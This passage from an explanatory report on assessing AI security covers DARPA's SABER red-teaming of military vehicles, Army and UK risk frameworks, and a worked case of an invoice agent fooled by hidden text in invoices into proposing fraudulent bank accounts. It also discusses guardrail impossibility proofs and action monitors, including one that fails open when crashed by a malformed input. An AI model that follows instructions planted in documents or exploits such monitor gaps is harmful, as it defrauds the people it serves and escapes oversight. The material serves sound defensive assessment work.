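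The programme will also test how much the red team needs to know about a model, using four planned levels of access: white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box". DARPA doesn't define the last one, but it used the term when answering a question about "no box" access, so it probably means that the attackers can't query the model at all. The army can reduce the risk from attacks that work only with white-box access by protecting the model file, but secrecy won't help much against attacks that also work with hidden-box access.

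To measure the red team's effectiveness, Bastian uses

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T is the time needed to create the attack and C is its cost, both rescaled, and the weights θ add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5), T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, R is 2.5. If the team later achieves the same slowdown in half the time and at half the cost, R rises to 3.5, an improvement of 41%. The goal for the last experiment with each vehicle is a 40% improvement, so the team could reach it without slowing the vehicle any further. Readers of a published R therefore also need P to know how much the attack reduced performance.

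In the formula for the drone, Bastian's presentation gives the mission failure rate as the performance under attack, which would make R fall as the attacks improved. The success rate under attack would work instead, and it fits his general definition.

SABER lasts 24 months. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that the first four months are for planning and the next nine are for work on the ground vehicle, with four exercises. Work on the drone takes another nine months, leaving about two to write up the results. Each event lasts at least seven days. DARPA planned to begin in November 2025, but the work may be running late, since the software company Kitware (2026) announced its two-year, $4 million contract only in May 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a second award, of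 $3.9 million.

No SABER results appear to be public. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so results may exist that will never be released. The programme does not include improving the vehicles' defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' builders.

### Laboratory results and evidence from operations

The laboratory evidence that attackers can fool vision models is strong, but the attackers in these tests controlled the image itself. Even the most robust classifiers in the earlier comparison misclassified a quarter of the attacked pictures, and without fusion, the maritime attacks created false ships with an average confidence between 0.5 and 0.8.

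There is little public evidence from military operations. The exercises in Kentucky and Morocco show that autonomous vehicles and AI-supported targeting can work outdoors with real soldiers, but not how the systems would cope with an enemy trying to deceive them. DARPA's statement that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operations predates the SABER exercises, and armed forces have good reasons to keep these attacks secret, whether they succeed or fail. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that the systems are safe.

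Field tests will narrow the gap slowly. If a red team does ten runs a day for seven days and none of its attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, even if all 70 runs were independent and under the same conditions. Splitting them between sun, rain and darkness leaves about 23 runs for each, and raises the upper limit to about 12%. An assessor can use the runs better by trying many attacks on recordings first and taking only the most successful ones outdoors. This could miss an attack that works only in the field, such as one that exploits glare, so some runs should go to attacks that can't be tested on recordings.

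SABER also leaves out language models, which armed forces already use. According to CBS News, operators in Morocco used Anthropic's Claude to query Project Maven, a targeting system. If the system processes captured documents or intercepted messages, an enemy could put instructions in them, and tests of SABER's two vehicles would not reveal this weakness.

### How armed forces combine the controls

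Bastian describes gaps in the people, processes, places and technology needed for AI red teaming. The Pentagon had no guidelines for certifying red teams, no tested procedures for them, no suitable testing ground and no adequate tools. Armed forces can't wait to fill all these gaps before they field AI, so they need a way to decide how many controls to apply to each system.

The US Army was still building its AI Layered Defense Framework in December 2024, when Swanson (2024), the army official leading the work, described it in *The Calculus of Caution*. The framework uses "layer" to mean a class of system rather than one control among several. Layer 1 systems are widely useful tools that could do only limited harm if compromised, so they get only basic mitigations. Layer 2 is for software of strategic value to fewer users. Layer 3 is for models that the army can't allow anyone to compromise,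 and these get the strongest defences available.

The aim is to use the fewest mitigations that bring the risk down to a reasonable level, because each one adds cost and delay. Swanson gives the example of a child's piggy bank, which doesn't need a bank vault's lock. This is sensible, but it requires the army to know how much each mitigation reduces the risk, and the field tests that would show this are missing. Without them, a programme manager may remove a control that seems redundant but is the only one that works.

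Programme managers use the framework's toolkit to assess their own systems and have deadlines to meet, so someone independent should check which layer they choose. A low-risk tool can also supply data to a critical one. A map application for finding somewhere to eat belongs in layer 1, but not if a convoy planner later uses the same map data.

Swanson defines risk as the possibility of failing to achieve the army's objectives. Under that definition, a safeguard that delays a mission can itself create risk, and harm to bystanders counts only if avoiding it is one of the objectives. The British rules start from a wider view that includes harm to anyone affected. UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive for everyone in the Ministry of Defence who develops, buys or uses AI. It covers all four kinds of control, and an assessor could test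 each of them:

| Kind of control | What JSP 936 asks for | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Training that includes unusual situations and a return to older ways of working | A crew finishes a task after the assessor switches off the AI |
| Policy | Approval at a level that depends on the residual risk | The risk rating, and the name of the person who accepted it |
| Process | A record of where all data came from, from collection until the AI uses it | The history of 20 training images chosen at random |
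| Technology | As few openings for an attacker as is reasonably practicable | The result of an attack on each sensor |

Two other requirements are especially relevant to physical systems. If a team tests a system somewhere other than its final environment, it must analyse the differences and mitigate them, so the Ministry of Defence couldn't rely on results from recorded images without doing this. Teams must also show how the AI behaves outside the conditions it was designed for, including when an adversary forces it outside them. Stopping may be right for a boat in a harbour but fatal for a vehicle under fire, so teams have to consider whether the system should stop safely or continue in a reduced form.

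The approval rule has a weakness because UK MoD defines residual risk as the severity that remains if the controls are "in place and working as intended". A team that overestimates its controls will report too low a risk, and a less senior person may then approve the system. Before accepting the rating, the approver should ask which controls somebody has attacked. Competence is another difficulty, because the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific jobs when the directive came out.

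### Attack or malfunction

After a vehicle makes a serious mistake, its operators may not be able to tell whether anyone attacked it. In a 2026 project for the British foreign ministry, RAND Europe analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure. It found that attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions and hard to trace to an attacker, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. Non-state attackers would be even harder to identify.

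A government that mistakes an attack for a malfunction may keep using the system while the enemy repeats the attack. It may also retaliate against a country that did nothing if it mistakes a malfunction for an attack. RAND also warns that some communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant for the conventional side could accidentally reach the nuclear side. These findings come from scenarios rather than real incidents, so they show how a crisis could develop but not how likely one is.

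Data fusion doesn't solve the problem of telling attacks from malfunctions. In the maritime system, an AIS contact without a matching radar return may come from a false message or a radar fault. If a fleet of drones has 50 unexplained detection failures a month from ordinary causes and an enemy causes five more, an investigator who always blamed malfunction would be right in 91% of cases but miss every attack.

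Before sending a system anywhere dangerous, operators need to know how often it fails in each kind of weather when nobody is attacking it. Otherwise they can't tell whether 55 failures are more than usual. They should also keep the raw sensor recordings so that investigators can run them through a clean copy of the model. If the copy gets the answer right, investigators should examine the vehicle's own model and hardware for tampering or faults. If the copy makes the same mistake, the cause was probably in the scene or the signal, and somebody may need to search the site for an adversarial patch.

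RAND recommends fallback options, communication channels with adversaries, and reviews after significant incidents. The fallback can be the same whatever caused the problem. For example, a boat that detects a ship no other sensor confirms can slow down and call its operator, and its owners can take longer to decide whether to accuse anyone.

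## From findings to a decision on residual risk

The wholesaler now has the red team's log, an audit of its bank account changes, the clerk's results on planted cases and the timings from a rehearsal. Someone has to use these to decide whether the invoice agent can keep running and how much residual risk the company will accept.

### Writing up one finding

A finding is a weakness that somebody has demonstrated. The assessor records it in enough detail for another person to check it, fix it and test the fix.

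In the red team exercise, the clerk approved one of the three fraudulent accounts that reached her. Suppose the call records show that she approved it because she called the new phone number on the hostile invoice and a tester answered. The numbers in this record and in the cost comparison after it are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Attack path | Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent propose a new bank account. The clerk phones the number printed on the invoice, and the fraudster confirms the change. |
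| Evidence | Of 300 hostile invoices, 12 fooled the agent. The clerk saw three of the 12 and approved one. Her call record shows a number that isn't on file. |
| Layers passed | Filter, agent and clerk. A colleague stopped the change during the five-day wait because she noticed the phone number, which nobody had asked her to check. |
| Harm | Loss of the supplier's next payment, 20,000 euros on average |
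| Fix | The payment software dials the number on file and holds the change until the clerk has made that call. |
| Owner | Head of accounts |
| Date | Fix working by 15 January, retest by 31 January |
| Remaining risk | About one fraudulent proposal in 100 may succeed, for example if the fraudster has diverted the supplier's phone line. This is an estimate until the retest. |

The five-day wait stopped the attack because one colleague did more than her job required. The record includes this reason so that readers don't mistake the wait for a reliable layer of defence. For the same reason, the cost comparison does not count the wait as protection. The finding stays open until the retest, even if the software's maker reports that the fix is installed.

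### Comparing three fixes

The head of accounts could instead train the clerks again, or have a second clerk repeat each call. Suppose the clerk currently approves 20% of the fraudulent proposals she sees. The last two columns show the yearly cost of each fix plus the expected loss from fraud, for one and for ten fraudulent proposals a year.

| Fix | Yearly cost (euros) | Frauds approved | Total with 1 proposal | Total with 10 proposals |
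| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20% | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Training (people) | 1,000 | 18% | 4,600 | 37,000 |
| Second clerk repeats the call (process) | 1,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Software dials the number on file (technology) | 3,000 | 1% | 3,200 | 5,000 |

The table assumes a small benefit from training because Ho and colleagues measured a small one for phishing. The second clerk only halves the losses, since both clerks may take the phone number from the same invoice.

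With one fraudulent proposal a year, the second clerk is the cheapest option by 200 euros, but with ten, the software is cheaper by 16,000. Nobody at the wholesaler knows how many frauds to expect, so the software is the better choice because the company loses little if attacks are rare. With the software, however, honest suppliers who have changed both their bank and their phone number will have to wait while staff verify the new number.

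### Building an assurance case

Closing this finding would show that one attack no longer works, but an outsider might have other ways to redirect a payment. To argue that none of them works, the assessor needs an assurance case, which is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) distinguishes an assurance case from a collection of tests because whoever writes the case has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

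The claim "an outsider cannot redirect a payment" is too broad to defend. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim identify the system and model versions, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. The wholesaler could claim that, with the versions tested in January, an outsider who controls a supplier's mailbox cannot change the account that receives its payments to that supplier. It would then have to state the one-in-100 risk of a diverted phone line as an exception.

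| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Friday run pays only the account in the supplier's record | A year of payments compared with the records | Someone can make a payment outside the run |
| The agent cannot change that account | Attempted edits with the agent's login failed | The agent has a second login |
| Any other change waits until a clerk has phoned the number on file | Planted cases and the January retest | An outsider can change the number on file |
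| The software holds the change even if its own check crashes | None | A crash lets the change through |

The last column lists "defeaters", statements that would undermine the argument if true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the author presents the case against the claim as well as the case for it.

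The fourth step is an untested assumption, and it would be false for some real controls. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a program that checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. If the check crashes, the action goes ahead, because the designers didn't want faulty checks to block legitimate work. Suppose the payment software works the same way, and the fraudster finds that an unusual character in an account number crashes the check. His account then takes effect without a phone call. The results from the failed edits and the planted cases are still accurate, but the claim is false. Those tests missed the flaw because none of them made the check crash.

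The evidence doesn't support the claim yet. The assessor could test it in an afternoon by disconnecting the phone system and entering malformed account numbers.

None of the four steps relies on the filter or the language model resisting an attack, a deliberate choice because the wholesaler can't inspect the model. Barrett and colleagues point out that companies building on advanced models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers don't currently provide one.

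### Why an average can hide a fatal gap

Managers often want a single score, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an assessor gives a company 9 out of 10 each for people, policy and process, and 1 for technology. The average is 7, the same as for a company that scores 7 on everything. If technology scored 1 because anyone with the agent's login can edit bank accounts, a competent attacker could steal the first company's money despite its high scores in the other areas.

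The average is misleading because an attacker can choose the route. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds through an invoice and every attack succeeds through an unchecked bulk upload, the average success rate across the two routes is about 50%, but a fraudster who finds the upload will succeed every time. Averages can also make a system look worse than it is, because one layer that always holds can protect a route where all the other layers are weak.

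The assessor should estimate how often an attack gets past all the layers on each route, and report the worst route first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

The wholesaler would need less of this work if it could buy a guardrail that provably stopped every hostile prompt. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no such guardrail can exist. He builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

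Vassilev considers a policy that blocks certain prompts, and a checker, which is a program that accepts a statement only if it is given a valid proof. He argues that for any checker, some true statement about the blocked prompts has no proof the checker would accept. The statement he uses is "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number of bits. The proof goes as follows:

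1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Imagine a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When it finds a proof of the statement for some prompt, it outputs that prompt and stops.
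3. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is far shorter than n.
4. If the program ever stopped, a short program would have output a prompt that provably has no short program. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the true statements from step 1 have no proof.

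These steps don't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would stop it. The search in step 2 even assumes that a program can identify the blocked prompts. A guardrail that blocked every prompt, though useless, would be a counterexample to the conclusion because no prompt could evade it.

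He also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. It is weaker still, because in one of its two cases the statement that the checker can't prove is false, and a checker shouldn't prove false statements.

NIST announced this proof in June 2026, after a peer-reviewed journal had published the paper. It presented the proof as showing that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust, and so as a reason to monitor and update security continuously. Vassilev, who works at NIST, recommends constant red teaming, promptly updating defenses against newly found attacks, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. The goal is to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford.

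This is good advice even if the proof doesn't establish it. The adaptive attacks that broke 12 published defences support it better than the theorem does.

### Which policies a guard can enforce exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) gives a more precise result. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a perfect guard as a program that blocks all of them and passes everything else. For a model that can output any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is "decidable", meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether a text is forbidden. This is because a perfect guard would itself be such a program.

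A guard can always check a text against a list of banned phrases, but it cannot always tell whether a program would delete a payment record when run. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s implies that no guard can predict this for every program. A ban on such programs is therefore undecidable, and every guard enforcing an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If such a guard lets nothing forbidden through, it must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

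This result has limits too. Real models have a maximum output length, and a perfect guard for outputs of limited length exists in principle, though it may be impractical to build. Amer and colleagues also stress that infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in ordinary use.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) generated 2.2 million random programs and checked whether each performed a forbidden action within a fixed number of steps. Among the programs he could classify with certainty, a check of 128 steps missed no unsafe ones. But he also shows how to write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Such a program defeats any checker that answers before using nearly all of the time limit.

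Low average error is therefore little comfort against an attacker. Amer and colleagues put a lower limit on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that an attacker is behind a given use, σ is the chance that the attack gets past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss if it does. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is hostile, the filter misses 20% of those, and each success costs 20,000 euros. One invoice in 5,000 is then hostile and gets past the filter. If the filter were the only defence, the expected loss would be 4 euros per invoice, or about 83,000 euros a year at 400 invoices a week.

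### Enforcing a narrow rule

Exact enforcement is much easier for actions than for text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. The hold on bank account changes works this way. The payment software only has to check for a record that a clerk has phoned the number on file about that account. It doesn't have to judge whether an invoice is hostile. Fooling the agent would not create that record, even if infinitely many prompts could fool it.

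Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines which rules a program can enforce by checking an agent's actions before they take effect. His example is an assistant that sends emails and payments. Applied to the wholesaler, his results and those of Amer and colleagues give:

| Rule | Exact enforcement? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new account takes effect before a recorded call about it | Yes | The software can look up the record |
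| No supplier receives more than 50,000 euros a day | Yes | The software can keep a running total |
| The supplier eventually confirms every payment | No | The money has gone before anyone knows whether a confirmation will come |
| No email reveals personal data to an unapproved address | Only as well as the judge | Something has to interpret the text, and it can be wrong |
| No program the agent writes will ever delete a record, judged from its text | No | The policy is undecidable |

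The wording of a rule can determine whether software can enforce it. For example, "The supplier confirms every payment" becomes enforceable if the wholesaler requires the confirmation before paying. Pérez-Acle similarly advises people who write requirements to ask for something the program visibly does, such as recording an approval before it writes anything.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard of this kind and uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the guard applies its rules correctly. The guard blocks an action if information is missing or a check fails. In simulated customer-service tasks, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the guard and none with it, and the share of tasks completed did not fall significantly.

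The guard reduced usefulness much more in a second test, where the agents had read-only permission. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changing anything, completion stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The guard also can't prevent harm done through the agent's words. In customer service and travel, attacks of that kind still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without the guard.

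The proof assumes that the guard receives accurate information, that every important action passes through the guard, and that the rules express what the organisation wants. An assessor has to check these assumptions separately. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft the rules and then corrected them by hand, and the proofs would not reveal a mistake in that step. At the wholesaler, a rule about changing accounts could be proved correct and still miss the duplicate supplier records mentioned earlier.

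### Deploy, restrict, fix or refuse

The finance director, who has the authority to accept the risk, makes the decision. She can deploy the agent as it is, restrict what it does, keep it switched off until someone fixes the problem, or refuse to use it.

She should set the acceptable level of risk before she sees the results, or she may be tempted to adjust it to fit them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for accepting risk against a threshold. She might require that the expected fraud loss be no more than 5,000 euros a year, even with ten fraudulent proposals, and that the assurance case have no untested step. The software fix would meet the first condition with an expected loss of 2,000 euros, but with a second clerk the expected loss would still be 20,000 euros. No option meets the second condition until somebody tests what happens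 when the check crashes.

Restricting the agent is the sensible choice for now. It can go on matching invoices to orders, but IT removes its tool for proposing bank accounts. The head of accounts herself phones the number on file about every bank account change, about two calls a week. If the agent passes the January retest, the finance director can restore the tool.

Refusing would make sense if nobody could make the hold reliable and the agent saved too little work to justify the risk. But refusing also carries risks, because hurried clerks can fall for a fake invoice too. Amer and colleagues argue that an assessment should count the harm a restriction causes as well as the harm it prevents.

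The finance director also has to understand what she is signing. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write down what they do and don't understand, and that somebody test whether they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the argument. The researchers designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on anyone. A simple version would ask her what happens to a pending account change if the phone system fails on a Friday, and if she doesn't know, she isn't ready to accept the risk.

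Her written decision should name the versions tested, the restrictions, the remaining risk and the person who will respond if an assumption fails. It should also separate proven claims from the testers' measurements and the company's expectations.

### When the assessment expires

The decision needs an expiry date because attackers improve even when the system stays the same. The red team's results for the filter and the agent may be out of date in six months, but the test of the agent's login can stay current indefinitely, because a program can attempt the forbidden edit every night and report if it succeeds.

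*Accountable partial understanding* points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system and changes that people manage, and that AI agents strain both assumptions. It recommends keeping track of events that invalidate the argument. For the wholesaler, these would include:

- a change to the model, its instructions, tools, data sources or software, with repeat tests chosen to match the change
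- an attack that gets past a layer the case relies on, even if a later layer stops it
- more fraud than the decision allowed for, such as three fraudulent proposals in a month when the estimate was at most ten a year
- a newly published attack on a control that the case depends on
- a new use for the agent, such as paying foreign suppliers or handling much larger sums

The finance director should decide in advance what the agent may do while a new assessment is under way. After a successful attack, the agent should immediately lose the tool for proposing accounts. A new use can wait until the assessment is finished.

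The expiry date also needs enforcing, because busy people let such dates pass. If the decision expires on 31 July, IT can schedule the agent to lose its permission to propose accounts at the end of that day. Unless the finance director renews the decision, the agent goes back to matching invoices on 1 August.
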